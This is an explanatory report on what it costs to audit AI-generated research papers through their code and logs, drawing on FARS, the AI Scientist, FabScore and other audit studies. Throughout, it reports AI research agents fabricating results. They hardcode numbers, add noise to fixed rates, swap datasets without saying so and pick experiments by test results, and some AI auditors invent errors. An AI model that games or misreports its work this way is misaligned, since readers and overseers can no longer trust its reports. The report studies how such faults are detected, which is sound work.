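# What It Costs to Audit AI-Generated Research Through Its Code and Logs, and Whether Audits Can Keep Pace

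## What is being audited, and how cheap papers have become

An automated research system is a program, built around large language models, that takes a project from a topic to a finished manuscript. It proposes a hypothesis, writes the code, runs the experiments, draws the figures and writes the text. Many of these systems work in machine learning or empirical finance, where experiments run entirely on computers. Their output looks like any other paper, with an abstract, tables and references. Auditing such a paper means checking its claims against what the system did. The cost of that check, relative to the cost of the paper, limits how much of this output anyone can rely on.

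### What a run leaves behind

The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities, is a well-documented case. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's experiments as a tree in which every node is one attempt. For each node the system stores the experiment script, a written plan, the error message if the script crashed, the running time, the measured results, another model's critique of the code, the plotting script, the figures, comments on those figures, and a label marking the node as buggy or not buggy. At the end of each of four stages, a language model picks the most promising node, and the next stage grows from that node alone, though the other branches stay on the disk.

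A run's trace is its full record of code, commands, logs, intermediate results and discarded experiments. A trace-level audit checks a paper's claims against that record. A claim here is a single statement that an auditor can check separately, such as a number in a table. A core claim directly supports the paper's main contribution.

Some developers publish the trace. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Analemma whose agents pass all their work through a shared workspace. During its first public run, the system committed its hypotheses, plans, code, logs, draft sections and papers to an open repository, including weak projects and negative results.

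Auditors need the code and logs because a paper may not show how its results were produced, as an invented example illustrates. A system tests whether a new way of ordering the training images makes a classifier more accurate. The standard dataset fails to download, so the loading code generates a small artificial dataset and uses that instead. The system trains the classifier from twelve random seeds (starting points), but the summary file passed to the writing step contains only the three best results. The baseline run hits its time limit before finishing, so the system types a baseline accuracy of 81.2 percent into the plotting script so that the figure will draw. The manuscript then reports that the new ordering raised accuracy on the standard dataset from 81.2 to 84.6 percent over three seeds.

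A referee would find almost nothing wrong from the text alone. The subtraction is right and the abstract agrees with the table. The text gives no sign that nine seeds are missing, it calls the artificial data by the real dataset's name, and a typed number looks exactly like a measured one. A suspicious reader might question the small number of seeds, but would find no other reason for doubt. The trace plainly shows all three faults: nine result files that the paper never mentions, a fallback branch in the loading code, and a constant in the plotting script.

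Real papers have faults of this kind. Analemma recruited volunteer reviewers, gave them each paper's code, logs and raw outputs, and required them to check the manuscript against these materials. In the 282 reviews that Tang and colleagues analyzed, covering 140 papers, 22 described made-up methods or baselines and 21 described fabricated results. Another 64 described faults in experimental design, which include suppressing unfavorable runs. Tang and colleagues conclude that a review of the text alone would miss the most serious of these errors. This is very plausible when a paper describes a method that its code never implements. But no second panel read the same papers without the code, logs and outputs, so nobody knows how many of the faults reviewers could have found from the text alone. Some were visible in the text, since 37 reviews described internal inconsistencies, such as numbers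 that differ between the abstract and a table.

### Four depths of checking

The shallowest check is manuscript review, in which the reviewer judges only the written paper. Conference referees normally work this way, as do the automated reviewers whose costs appear below. Some of these automated reviewers can execute code, but they use it to check the paper's arithmetic and never open the project behind it.

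A static check, in which the auditor reads the code, logs and stored results but runs nothing, costs more. The auditor may be a person or a coding agent, which is a language model that can open files, run commands and act on the results. A static check could catch all three faults in the invented case, as long as the system kept the files and the auditor opened the right ones. Its cost grows with the size of the trace, which can be very large for an automated run.

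Next, the auditor re-executes selected results by picking a few claims, running the code behind them again and comparing the output with the paper. This exposes faults that are hard to see by reading, such as a stored result that came from an earlier version of the script. Re-execution also requires the data, a working software environment and often a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip most machine learning runs on. Each node in the AI Scientist's tree may run for at most one hour, so rerunning one on similar hardware should take no more than an hour.

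Full re-execution repeats everything. The computing bill then approaches that of the original experiments, and somebody has to repair whatever no longer runs.

This order reflects cost, not thoroughness. For example, rerunning the plotting script from the invented case will produce exactly 81.2 every time, so an auditor who reruns the code without reading it would report a perfect reproduction.

### Minutes, tokens, computing time and dollars

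Audits use human time, tokens, computing time and money. A token is the unit of text, roughly a short word or part of one, by which providers measure and bill model use. These resources are hard to add up in dollars because the rates for converting the other three vary widely.

ZeroPaper is an open template that runs inside a commercial coding agent and goes from finding a problem to a simulated referee report. According to *ZeroPaper* (Lopez-Lira, 2026), a subscription of about $200 a month supports roughly 100 papers, or $2 each, while the same work at per-token prices costs about $2,000 a paper, or a thousand times as much. The subscription price is what the user pays, and the per-token price is probably closer to what a large organization without such a plan would pay.

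Tokens are a steadier measure, but a token from one model can cost many times as much as a token from another, and providers charge more for output tokens than for input tokens.

The FARS run produced 166 papers in 417 hours, an average of one every 2.51 hours. That figure doesn't show how long any one paper took, because many projects ran in parallel on a cluster of 160 GPUs. The average paper used less than about 400 GPU-hours, which is what it would have used if every GPU had worked the whole time.

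Human minutes are the hardest to price. Most peer reviewers work unpaid, so their time is counted as free, even though it is the only input that can't be increased on demand. An audit that needs $3 of tokens and 40 minutes of an expert's time costs more than $3. It is sensible to list the four quantities side by side, and to state the prices used in any conversion to dollars.

### What a paper costs to make

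In 2025, a paper by the AI Scientist passed peer review at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The system produced it within 15 hours for about $140, according to an estimate by Jeff Clune, one of its developers, in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*. The workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions and rejected two other papers from the same system.

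The $140 presumably leaves out the time the team spent filtering outputs by hand at every stage. Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that producing the unselected papers as well would have raised the total cost. One of their criteria for submission was whether the code correctly implemented the idea and ran without errors, so people who knew the system well had already done a small trace-level audit of the three papers they submitted.

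FARS has the most complete cost accounts. Its run used 21.6 billion tokens and cost about $186,000, including GPUs. Tang and colleagues calculate that this is roughly 130 million tokens and $1,120 per paper. That average includes every paper the system finished, and most were not good. The mean rating was 3.17, and the threshold for acceptance is 6. Only 16 of the 140 reviewed papers averaged a 6, and 14 of those had a single reviewer. The total cost comes to more than $11,000 for each paper that reached the threshold.

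The price per paper has not been falling. The first version of the AI Scientist made papers for as little as $15 in 2024, according to *AI researchers are coming* (Sachs, 2026). The figures of $15, $140 and $1,120 come from different systems that count costs differently, so they are not a price index. But they are consistent with developers now buying more experiments per paper. In tests of the AI Scientist, an automated reviewer gave higher scores to papers produced with more experimental nodes. Even the most expensive of these papers costs much less than the months of salary behind an ordinary one.

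Papers in finance have been produced much faster. In *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, Novy-Marx and Velikov (2026) mined accounting data for more than 30,000 candidate signals that might predict stock returns. They kept the 95 that passed a strict testing protocol and generated a template report of results for each. The language model Claude Opus 4.1 then wrote four complete papers per signal, each with a different theory of why the signal works. It produced the 380 papers in roughly 12 hours, or about one every two minutes, according to Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work*. The 12 hours seem to cover the hypotheses and the writing, but not the data mining.

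The trace also matters here because, even when every number in a paper is correct, its reader cannot see the three other papers that explain the same numbers with different theories, or the thousands of discarded candidates. Scholars call fitting a theory to known results HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known), and Novy-Marx and Velikov warn that their method could "industrialize" it. But four papers share each set of results, so an auditor needs only 95 checks of the numbers to cover all 380 papers.

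### What it costs to review the manuscript

Peer review was under strain before any of these systems submitted papers in bulk. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about double the year before, and that its program committee tripled to 28,000 people. The organizers report more than 30,000 initial submissions. All of the committee's work goes into reviewing manuscripts.

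AAAI also tried automated review, as Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. Their system generated one review for each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review, in less than a day and for under $1 per paper. OpenAI donated credits to cover the total, which was less than $23,000. The system worked from each paper's PDF, and could search the web for related work and run short pieces of code to test the paper's mathematics.

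More elaborate reviewers cost slightly more. ScholarPeer, a system from Google, assigns separate agents to summarize the paper, search the literature, look for missing comparisons and question the paper's soundness. Goyal, Parmar and colleagues (2026) report in *ScholarPeer* that each review takes about 20 model calls, reads 429,000 tokens, writes 26,000 and costs $1.20. One review takes about 10 minutes, but the average drops to 56 seconds when reviews run in batches of 20, which is another reason to be careful with time as a unit. The reviewer uses about one token for every 285 that FARS used to produce a paper.

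Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) compared the price and performance of AI reviewers in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning, and counted how many each reviewer found. Their own system, Skepthical, retrieves the cited papers, checks equations with computer algebra and recomputes numbers in Python. The table gives the results for astrophysics, the field for which they report each reviewer's cost. The prices for Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, are estimated from token counts because the runs used a flat subscription.

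| Reviewer | Dollars per paper | Time per paper | Share of planted errors it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model call, one-sentence prompt | 0.45 | about 1 min | 12–61%, depending on the model |
| One model call, long instructions | 0.55 | about 2 min | 37–61%, depending on the model |
| Claude Code, one-sentence prompt | 0.33 | 1.4 min | 29% |
| Claude Code, long instructions | 1.73 | 8.7 min | 61% |
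| Skepthical | 2.41 | about 24 min | 71% |

Money buys something here, but less than the last row suggests. A single call to GPT-5.5 with a 471-word prompt found 69 percent of the same errors, and the gap to Skepthical is too small to be significant. The clearer difference lies in wrong accusations. On clean copies of the astrophysics papers, 17 percent of the flags from that single call were clearly false, against 3 percent for Skepthical. (These are shares of the flags raised. The share of sound papers that a reviewer would wrongly flag is a different quantity, and Zubeldia and colleagues do not use it.)

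A decent automated manuscript review costs between 50 cents and $2.50. This is around 1 percent of the estimated price of the AI Scientist's workshop paper and at most 0.2 percent of the price of the average FARS paper, but for a $2 ZeroPaper manuscript, the review can cost as much as the writing. The planted errors were all in the text: a misquoted citation, a flipped sign, percentages that add up to more than 100. A reviewer that found all of them still could not tell that a baseline of 81.2 came from a line in a plotting script.

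## The cheapest audit: one model reads the paper, logs and code

The cheapest way to audit more than the manuscript is a static check, in which a language model is given the paper, code and logs in one prompt and asked whether something is wrong. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) measured how much the code and logs help, using projects from two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of the AI Scientist.

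### Four flaws, one question each

Luo and colleagues looked for four flaws. A system may choose easy test datasets (inappropriate benchmark selection), let test data into training (data leakage), report only the measures that make its method look good (metric misuse), or try many variants on the test data and report the best one (post-hoc selection bias). Both systems worked on an invented task, sorting strings of colored shapes by a hidden rule, so that no model could have memorized the answers.

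Neither system trained on the test data, but both let test results influence which experiment to report. In one trial setup, Luo and colleagues inverted the test scores of five finished experiments, so that the one with the worst training and validation results had the best test result, and then had the AI Scientist choose among them. It picked that experiment 49 percent of the time, but had never picked it before the inversion. In five of 20 other runs, it used only part of the supplied data or made up its own, and the papers sometimes did not mention this. In three of those five runs, it reported 100 percent test accuracy, although the researchers had deliberately mislabeled at least a fifth of the supplied test examples.

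For the detection experiment, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 cases per flaw, half of them flawed, and labeled them by hand. Data leakage and metric misuse were too rare to provide 100 flawed cases each, so the researchers planted them. For example, they edited a project's code so that the training set included the test set, and altered the logs to match.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models at the time, then answered yes or no for each case and justified its answer. In one condition it received the task description, the paper and a few rules for recognizing the flaw, such as checking whether the system had tuned its settings on test data. In the other it also received the code and execution logs, which for post-hoc selection covered every experiment the system had attempted.

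Luo and colleagues don't report how long these prompts were or what they cost. At ScholarPeer's prices, one call over 400,000 tokens of logs would probably cost about a dollar, and a call over the logs of a short run would cost much less. A project as large as the average FARS paper could easily produce more logs than fit in a single prompt.

The table shows the detection rate (the share of flawed cases that the model flags) and the false alarm rate (the share of sound cases that it flags).

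| Flaw | Detection rate, paper alone | False alarm rate, paper alone | Detection rate, with logs and code | False alarm rate, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmark selection | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection bias | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 47.0% | 44.3% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

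The model gave the right answer in 51.4 percent of cases when it read only the paper, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its accuracy rose to 74.0 percent when it also read the logs and code.

The experiment's design probably explains part of this contrast. Luo and colleagues planted data leakage in the code and logs, and they mention no change to the manuscript. If the manuscript stayed the same, it contained no evidence of the flaw, and a model that read nothing else could only guess. Post-hoc selection seems like a fairer test, because the systems do it unprompted. For that flaw, the detection rate doubled while the false alarm rate barely changed. The true gain may be larger, because the experiment may have used a faulty prompt. The published prompt for post-hoc selection ends by asking whether the paper involves data leakage, which is apparently a copying error.

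Benchmark selection has the highest false alarm rate, probably because deciding whether a dataset is too easy for the research question takes judgment, even with the logs. For all four flaws, the model had an easier job than a real auditor because each prompt named the flaw and explained how to find it.

### What the rates mean for 1,000 papers

Half of the cases in this experiment were flawed. When flawed papers are rarer, the same model produces many more wrong flags for each correct one. Suppose that 100 papers in a batch of 1,000 have the flaw. At its overall rates in the experiment, the model would flag about 78 of them and 270 of the 900 sound papers, so fewer than one flag in four would be correct.

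| Flawed papers per 1,000 | Flawed papers flagged | Sound papers flagged | Share of flags that are right | Flawed papers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78 | 270 | 22% | 22 |
| 300 | 235 | 210 | 53% | 65 |
| 500 | 392 | 150 | 72% | 108 |

A flag multiplies the odds that a paper is flawed by a factor equal to the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate. That factor is about 2.6 here, so a flag is useful but modest evidence. For the model that read only the paper, the factor is 1.06, so a flag barely changes the odds.

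These numbers cover one question per paper, but an auditor would want to ask all four. If errors on the four questions were independent, 77 percent of sound papers would receive at least one false flag. The errors probably overlap, which would lower that figure, but not below 42 percent, the false-flag rate for the benchmark question alone.

Someone then has to check the flags. A single line of code may be enough to confirm a real flaw, but clearing a sound paper means finding the passage the model misread and checking that nothing else supports the accusation. As an illustration, if each model call costs $1, the calls for the batch with 100 flawed papers cost $1,000. If each flag takes an expert 30 minutes at $50 an hour, the 348 flags take 174 hours and cost $8,700, and 135 of those hours go to papers with nothing wrong. Even if the calls were free, the total would fall by only about a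 tenth.

The model still saves about two-thirds of the 500 hours an expert would need to spend 30 minutes on every paper, but its flags miss 22 papers. Cheap flags may therefore work better for triage (deciding which projects get a more expensive check) than as verdicts.

Software maintainers have already run into this problem with AI-generated reports of security flaws. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), curl, a widely used data transfer tool, permanently stopped offering rewards for security reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5 percent. Having more models vet the flags doesn't reliably help. In another case from the paper, more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to argue against the finding, unanimously endorsed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, and it took a practical test to show that the flaw did not exist.

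Putting many papers into one prompt to save on calls is also risky. Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted 450 errors in 150 academic papers and asked language models to find them. The models found 50 percent of the errors in single documents and 60 percent in small batches, but the sample was too small to show whether that difference was real. In large batches they found 2.8 percent, and they made up errors instead of reporting that they had found none. In the example above, batching would save perhaps a few hundred dollars and add an unknown number of false alarms.

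### What newer models change

Gemini 2.5 Flash is several model generations old. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used newer models both to write papers and to audit them. In its test setup, ResearchArena, three commercial coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code) produced 117 papers in 13 areas of computer science, at about $9 per paper. An automated reviewer from Stanford scored the papers from the manuscripts alone. Then all three agents reviewed every paper with read-only access to the project's files, which made 351 reviews. They were told to compare every number in the paper's tables with the stored results, look in the logs for signs of real training runs, and check that the code implemented the method in the text. This takes many steps per paper, so it costs more than a single model call, but Zhang and colleagues do not price the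 reviews separately.

With the files open, average scores fell by 0.85 points on a ten-point scale for papers by Claude Code, 0.42 for Codex and 0.86 for Kimi Code. The reviewers also changed, so the files may not account for the whole drop. Kimi Code, the most lenient of the three new reviewers, gave all three groups of papers higher average scores than the Stanford reviewer had given them from the text alone. Codex was the strictest, and its average was 2.8 points below Kimi Code's, a gap more than three times the largest drop.

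The mismatches between papers and files are better evidence than the scores. Two of the researchers inspected every paper together with its files and reviews. One paper by Claude Code claims tests on 87 benchmark programs, but the files support only 20. In one project, Kimi Code wrote the desired results into the code and generated its "measurements" by adding random variation to them.

Zhang and colleagues report mismatch rates of 5 percent for Codex and 77 percent for Kimi Code in their abstract, and 31 percent for Claude Code in the text. According to their counts on the project's website, these rates include only papers whose results and experimental settings both disagree with the files. Counting papers with either kind of mismatch raises the rates to 13 percent for Codex, 72 percent for Claude Code and 100 percent for Kimi Code.

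The share of flawed papers, on which the workload calculation depends, varies widely with the system that wrote them. The odds of a mismatch were about 17 times as high for a Claude Code paper as for a Codex paper, whereas a flag in the experiment by Luo and colleagues raises the odds by a factor of 2.6. An auditor might learn more from knowing which agent wrote a paper than from the flag. Codex's rate is low partly because it attempted less. It planned about half as many experiments per paper as Claude Code, and Zhang and colleagues judged 41 percent of its papers too thin in their experiments, against 26 percent for Claude Code.

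Zhang and colleagues publish no detection or false alarm rates for the reviewers, so their results don't show whether the newer auditors were more accurate. Kimi Code's checks were superficial and sometimes wrong, but Zhang and colleagues confirmed most of the problems that Codex and Claude Code raised. That is a much higher share than one correct flag in four, but the difference could come from the number of flawed papers. Of all the papers, 62 percent had a mismatch, and at that level even the rates from 2025 would make about four flags in five correct. The inspectors had also read the reviews before judging the papers, so they may have missed flaws that every reviewer missed.

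*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) reports both rates for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, which judged 81 faulty and 150 correct short pieces of scientific code without a paper or logs. In a single reading, it flagged 61.7 percent of the faulty pieces and 19.8 percent of the correct ones. Dong also had the model read each piece eight times and counted it as flagged if any reading flagged it, which raised the rates to 72.8 and 36.0 percent. In a batch of 1,000 pieces with 100 faulty ones, 26 percent of the flags from one reading would be correct, compared with 18 percent from eight. The extra readings would find 11 more faulty pieces and add about 146 false alarms.

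The same model did much better on reported results. Dong built 74 small projects, each with a program, a run log, a results file and a report. In 25 faulty versions, the log, results file and report all gave the same wrong number, so comparing them could not reveal the error. Over four readings, the model flagged 23 of the 25. It also flagged 12 of the 74 clean projects, but Dong checked each flag and found that eight pointed to real defects introduced by accident. The other four, 5 percent of the clean projects, were false alarms. At these rates, if a tenth of the projects in a batch were faulty, about two in three flags would be right.

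Dong's accidental defects also suggest that the 30 percent false alarm rate from 2025 may be too high. The cases Luo and colleagues labeled as sound came from systems that sometimes swapped datasets without disclosure, so some of the "false" alarms may have pointed to real problems outside the four categories. Luo and colleagues do not report checking these alarms individually. If a third of them were justified, the true rate would be 20 percent, which would still mean 180 wrongly flagged papers in a batch with 900 sound ones.

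The result of 23 out of 25 probably would not carry over to machine learning papers. The model usually caught the wrong numbers by working out the answer from the code. In one case it calculated that a measure of the difference between two probability distributions should be 1, where the report gave 1,000. An auditor cannot calculate the accuracy of a trained image classifier that way. If a system invents an accuracy and writes it consistently into the log, the results file and the paper, and the code looks normal, an auditor would have to repeat the training to detect it.

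## Checking every reported number in 144 papers

FabScore, an auditing pipeline from the National University of Singapore and several other institutions, runs code only for claims that it cannot settle by reading. In *FabScore*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the pipeline to 144 AI-generated papers and obtained verdicts on 6,978 claims, about 48 per paper. The pipeline gives a verdict on each reported number and cites the file or line of code that supports the verdict, whereas Luo and colleagues asked for one answer per flaw for a whole paper.

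### From a paper to a list of verdicts

A coding agent does all the work. It first lists the paper's claims, recording each number in a table with its row and column headings, each figure by its label and caption, and each number in the results section's text that isn't already in a table. It skips settings such as batch size, because the system chose them rather than measured them. It also skips statements without numbers, so it doesn't judge claims such as "our method is more robust".

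The agent then does a static check. It reads the paper and the project's files in a single session and sorts all the claims without running anything. Stored results may support a claim, or the code may plainly contradict it. If neither settles the claim but the project contains a script that could, the agent defers it. A finished image in the project folder does not count as support for a figure, so the agent has to find the data behind the plot.

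The agent then opens a new session for each deferred claim. Its instructions are to look first at what earlier sessions produced, and otherwise to run the "minimal useful command". If a results file is missing, the agent must try to regenerate it with the project's own scripts before reporting a problem with the paper.

Finally, every claim gets one of six verdicts. Chen and colleagues report the two kinds of unverifiable claim together.

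| Verdict | Meaning | Share of 6,978 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The code, the stored results or a new run support the claim | 50.0% |
| No code files, or insufficient evidence | The project has no relevant code, or too little to decide | 28.8% |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from the data in the paper | 1.4% |
| Experiment fabrication | The code carries out a different procedure from the one in the paper | 16.8% |
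| Result fabrication | The reported number differs from what the code produced | 3.0% |

If a claim has several faults, it gets the first label that applies in this order: data, experiment, result. In the invented paper from the first section, the baseline of 81.2 percent was typed in and the dataset was swapped, so the baseline would count as data fabrication.

The three fabrication verdicts cover 21.2 percent of the claims. A fabrication verdict means that the paper doesn't match the project, whether or not anyone intended the mismatch. A bug in a formula counts as experiment fabrication, and a number copied from the wrong run counts as result fabrication. Copying errors of this kind seem to be common. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labeled 256 numbers by hand in papers from a different set of research agents, and found 53 that the right source did not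 support. Of those, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, run or statistic. In one case the agent had reported a standard deviation as an average error.

Other mismatches are harder to explain as carelessness. One Agents4Science paper reports a success rate of 85.5 percent, defined as the share of trials that reached the goal. Its evaluation script starts from a fixed rate of 0.85 and adds random noise.

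Running the static check before execution can lower the cost. The static check covers all 48 or so claims in one session, while execution takes a session per claim and may need a GPU. Later sessions reuse a run's output, so one run can be enough to check a whole table. Chen and colleagues do not report how many claims reached execution, so readers cannot calculate the saving.

### From 10 percent of papers to 81.5 percent

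The papers came from three automated systems and one conference. The conference, Agents4Science 2025, accepted papers with an AI as the main author and allowed people to help. MLR-Agent is a simple research agent, also from 2025, and the AI Scientist papers date from 2024. The sample contains only papers with available code.

| Source | Papers | Claims | Verified | Unverifiable | Fabricated | Papers with at least one fabrication |
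|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARS | 30 | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| AI Scientist | 30 | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent | 30 | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |

Sixty-nine of the 144 papers have at least one mismatch, and those 69 average about 21 each. One hardcoded value can invalidate a whole table, so there are many more fabricated claims than separate mistakes.

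The accepted conference papers have a much smaller share of fabricated claims than the rejected ones, partly because the agent couldn't check most of what they reported. The 27 accepted papers account for about five-sixths of all the unverifiable claims in the study. Among the claims that the agent could decide, 37 percent were fabricated in accepted papers and 64 percent in rejected ones. That gap is still large, but the 11.7 percent in the table makes the accepted papers look better than they should. An author who publishes only part of the code will get fewer fabrication verdicts, because missing code doesn't count as a contradiction under FabScore's rules.

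FARS did best by a wide margin. Chen and colleagues suggest that its newer models and multi-agent design may explain this. Its writing stage also checks the manuscript's numbers against the stored results before the paper is finished, according to Tang and colleagues, and this probably helped too. The $1,120 average cost therefore already includes a check similar to the audit's.

Even so, FARS papers may have more problems than FabScore found. Analemma's volunteer reviewers, who also had the code and logs, recorded integrity violations in 39 of 140 papers, or 27.9 percent. FabScore found fabrications in three of 30, or 10 percent. The reviewers used wider criteria that included invented citations, and with only 30 papers in FabScore's sample, the true rate of fabrication could easily be anywhere from 2 to 26 percent. The two results are therefore compatible, but they don't show that FabScore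 caught everything.

Chen and colleagues also checked how many of these mismatches the conference's AI reviewers had noticed. FabScore flagged 1,027 claims in 38 Agents4Science papers, and the AI reviews criticized 142 of them, or 13.8 percent. The share was 51.9 percent for data fabrication but only 10.2 percent for experiment fabrication, which usually shows only in the code. A review had to mention the particular claim to count, so one that said all the experiments looked simulated might have received no credit for the individual numbers. But most of the reviews that caught something had found a contradiction within the paper, and only 4.1 percent had compared the text with code.

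### Reading found more than rerunning

The 206 result fabrications are the best evidence for reading a project's files before rerunning its code. In 85.9 percent of them, the reported value conflicted with a log or other file already in the project. One FARS paper reports an improvement of about 10 percentage points, but its results file shows 2.2. Only 10.2 percent were found because a new run gave a different number. In most of the rest, the reported value was mathematically impossible.

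This strong result applies only to result fabrications, which are 14 percent of all the fabrications. The other 1,273 cases concern the data or the experiment, and Chen and colleagues don't say at which stage the agent found them. Reading was probably enough to find many of them. An auditor can see in the code that a simulation or a hardcoded value replaced part of the experiment, as happened in 44.6 percent of the experiment fabrications, or that a formula or metric was wrong, as in another 24.0 percent.

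The 10.2 percent also understates what rerunning could find. FabScore reruns experiments only when reading the files doesn't settle a claim, and it does so on a server with a single H200, a powerful data-center GPU. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that long experiments were hard to reproduce within practical limits. They describe the verified half of the claims as "successfully reproduced", but the agent is allowed to verify a claim from stored files alone. That check would miss a result invented consistently in every file.

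An ordinary program might find some of these errors without a language model, since so many show up as conflicts with stored files. *VeriLoop* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites the 85.9 percent figure as a reason to try this. Its scripts look for each reported decimal in the logs and scan the code for suspicious patterns, such as a typed-in accuracy or artificial data that replaces a missing file. They run in milliseconds. On 16 small projects, they blocked five of the seven defective ones, though one of those for the wrong reason. They also blocked two of the nine clean projects. In one of these, the report described a value as "1.4598 percentage points below" another, while the log contained −1.4598.

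Yang and colleagues had looked at those 16 projects while developing the scripts, so the results on new projects matter more. In 18 new clean runs, the scripts wrongly flagged 0.69 percent of the numbers. At that rate, a paper with 48 numbers would have a 28 percent chance of at least one false flag if the errors were independent.

A more basic problem with searching the files for a number is that a large project contains so many numbers that almost any value turns up somewhere. In the papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied, a simple search accepted 87 to 95 percent of the unsupported numbers. Their program therefore also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the results file. It also repeats the search with slightly altered values to see whether a wrong number would have matched equally well. The program certified 85 of the labeled claims, and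 78 of those were correct.

The program certifies only about 23 percent of the claims in a typical paper, which would be 11 of the 48 in an average FabScore paper. Most of the claims it can't certify are also correct, so failing this test is not evidence of an error. A program like this could reduce the agent's workload by perhaps a fifth at almost no cost, but it would occasionally certify a wrong number.

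### Two experts for every flag

To check whether FabScore flagged claims correctly, Chen and colleagues recruited six people with experience in AI research. They ran the pipeline twice on 30 of the papers, once with Claude Code (using Claude Sonnet 4.6) and once with Codex (using GPT-5.4). Two experts independently judged each flagged claim, then discussed it until they agreed.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
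|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged as fabricated | 144 | 337 |
| Flags that the experts confirmed | 142 | 270 |
| Precision (share of flags confirmed) | 98.6% | 80.1% |
| Confirmed flags with the right type of fabrication | 83.8% | 92.2% |

Claude Code wrongly flagged at most two of the 30 papers, while the model in the experiment by Luo and colleagues wrongly flagged 30 percent of sound cases. The difference is probably partly because FabScore requires visible evidence of a contradiction and has a separate verdict for doubtful claims. Codex followed this rule less well. In 54 of its 67 wrong flags, it alleged experiment fabrication where the experts saw too little evidence to decide. The experts could see the agent's explanation while they judged each flag, which may have made them somewhat more likely to agree.

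Claude Code's most frequent mistake, which also affects the 85.9 percent figure, was to report a result fabrication where the experts found that the experiment itself was at fault. In these 18 cases, it had noticed that a number did not match a log but had not looked further into the code. Some of the 206 result fabrications in the full study are therefore probably experiment fabrications that the agent did not examine closely enough. The mismatches are still real, but fixing only the number would leave the underlying fault in place.

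Validating the flags took two human judgments each, or 288 for Claude Code and 674 for Codex, before any discussion. Chen and colleagues do not report how long this took. If each judgment took 10 minutes and labor cost $50 an hour, checking Claude Code's flags would take 48 hours and cost $2,400, or $80 per paper. The true cost could be much lower for papers in which one line of code explains dozens of flags.

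High precision saves money mainly by making expert review optional for some uses. If the 98.6 percent precision holds for all 144 papers, only about 21 of the 1,479 fabrication verdicts are wrong. Someone estimating how common fabrication is could accept that error and skip expert review, but someone who wants to reject a paper or accuse an author would still need it.

### The cost of each flaw found

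Neither the *FabScore* paper nor its code release's README gives the tokens, running time or dollars used per audited paper. The README describes options to stop after listing the claims or after the static check, so a user could measure these separately for each stage.

A similar kind of audit gives a rough idea of the price. According to *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 can audit one task from an AI benchmark, without running it, for about $0.60 on average. The price was low mainly because most of the input tokens were repeats billed at a tenth of the normal rate. A research project is probably larger than a benchmark task, so $0.60 per session may be too low an estimate for FabScore.

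Suppose, however, that every FabScore session costs $0.60 and that 12 of a paper's 48 claims need execution. The audit then takes 14 sessions (one to list the claims, one for the static check and one for each of the 12 claims) and costs $8.40, plus any GPU time. Without the static check, all 48 claims would need their own session, and the model cost would be $29.40. On these assumptions, the static check saves about 70 percent of the model cost, and the $80 of expert time is still by far the largest expense.

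The cost of finding each flaw depends heavily on who wrote the papers. At $8.40 per paper, auditing the 27 rejected conference papers would cost about $230 and find about 740 fabricated claims, at 31 cents each. Auditing the 30 FARS papers would cost about $250 and find about five, at $50 each. As research systems improve, the cost of finding each flaw may rise even if the cost of auditing each paper stays the same.

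These calculations cover only the flaws that FabScore found. Chen and colleagues did not measure its detection rate, which they call recall, because finding every fabrication in a paper by hand was too laborious. High precision is weak evidence of a high detection rate, because an agent that flagged only the most blatant case in each paper would have excellent precision and a low cost per flag but would miss every other case.

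The comparison between the two agents puts an upper limit on Claude Code's detection rate, though Chen and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. The experts confirmed 270 fabrications from Codex, so the 30 papers contain at least that many. Claude Code found 142, at most 53 percent of the total. This assumes that both agents divided the papers into claims in roughly the same way. If the same limit applied to all 144 papers, about 40 percent or more of the claims would be fabricated, instead of 21.2 percent. That is a large extrapolation from 30 papers, but it suggests that the headline figure is too low.

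Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code for the full study because they considered precision critical, which makes sense for a study that publishes accusations. Codex may be the better choice for an auditor who wants to find as many flaws as possible. At the assumed rates for expert time, checking costs about $17 per confirmed flaw with Claude Code and $21 with Codex, but Codex finds almost twice as many.

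Experts could estimate the detection rate by checking only a random sample of the claims that FabScore had verified or left undecided, and using it to estimate how many fabrications the agent had missed overall. Until someone does this, we don't know how much it costs to find most of the flaws in a paper, even if running FabScore once costs only a few dollars.

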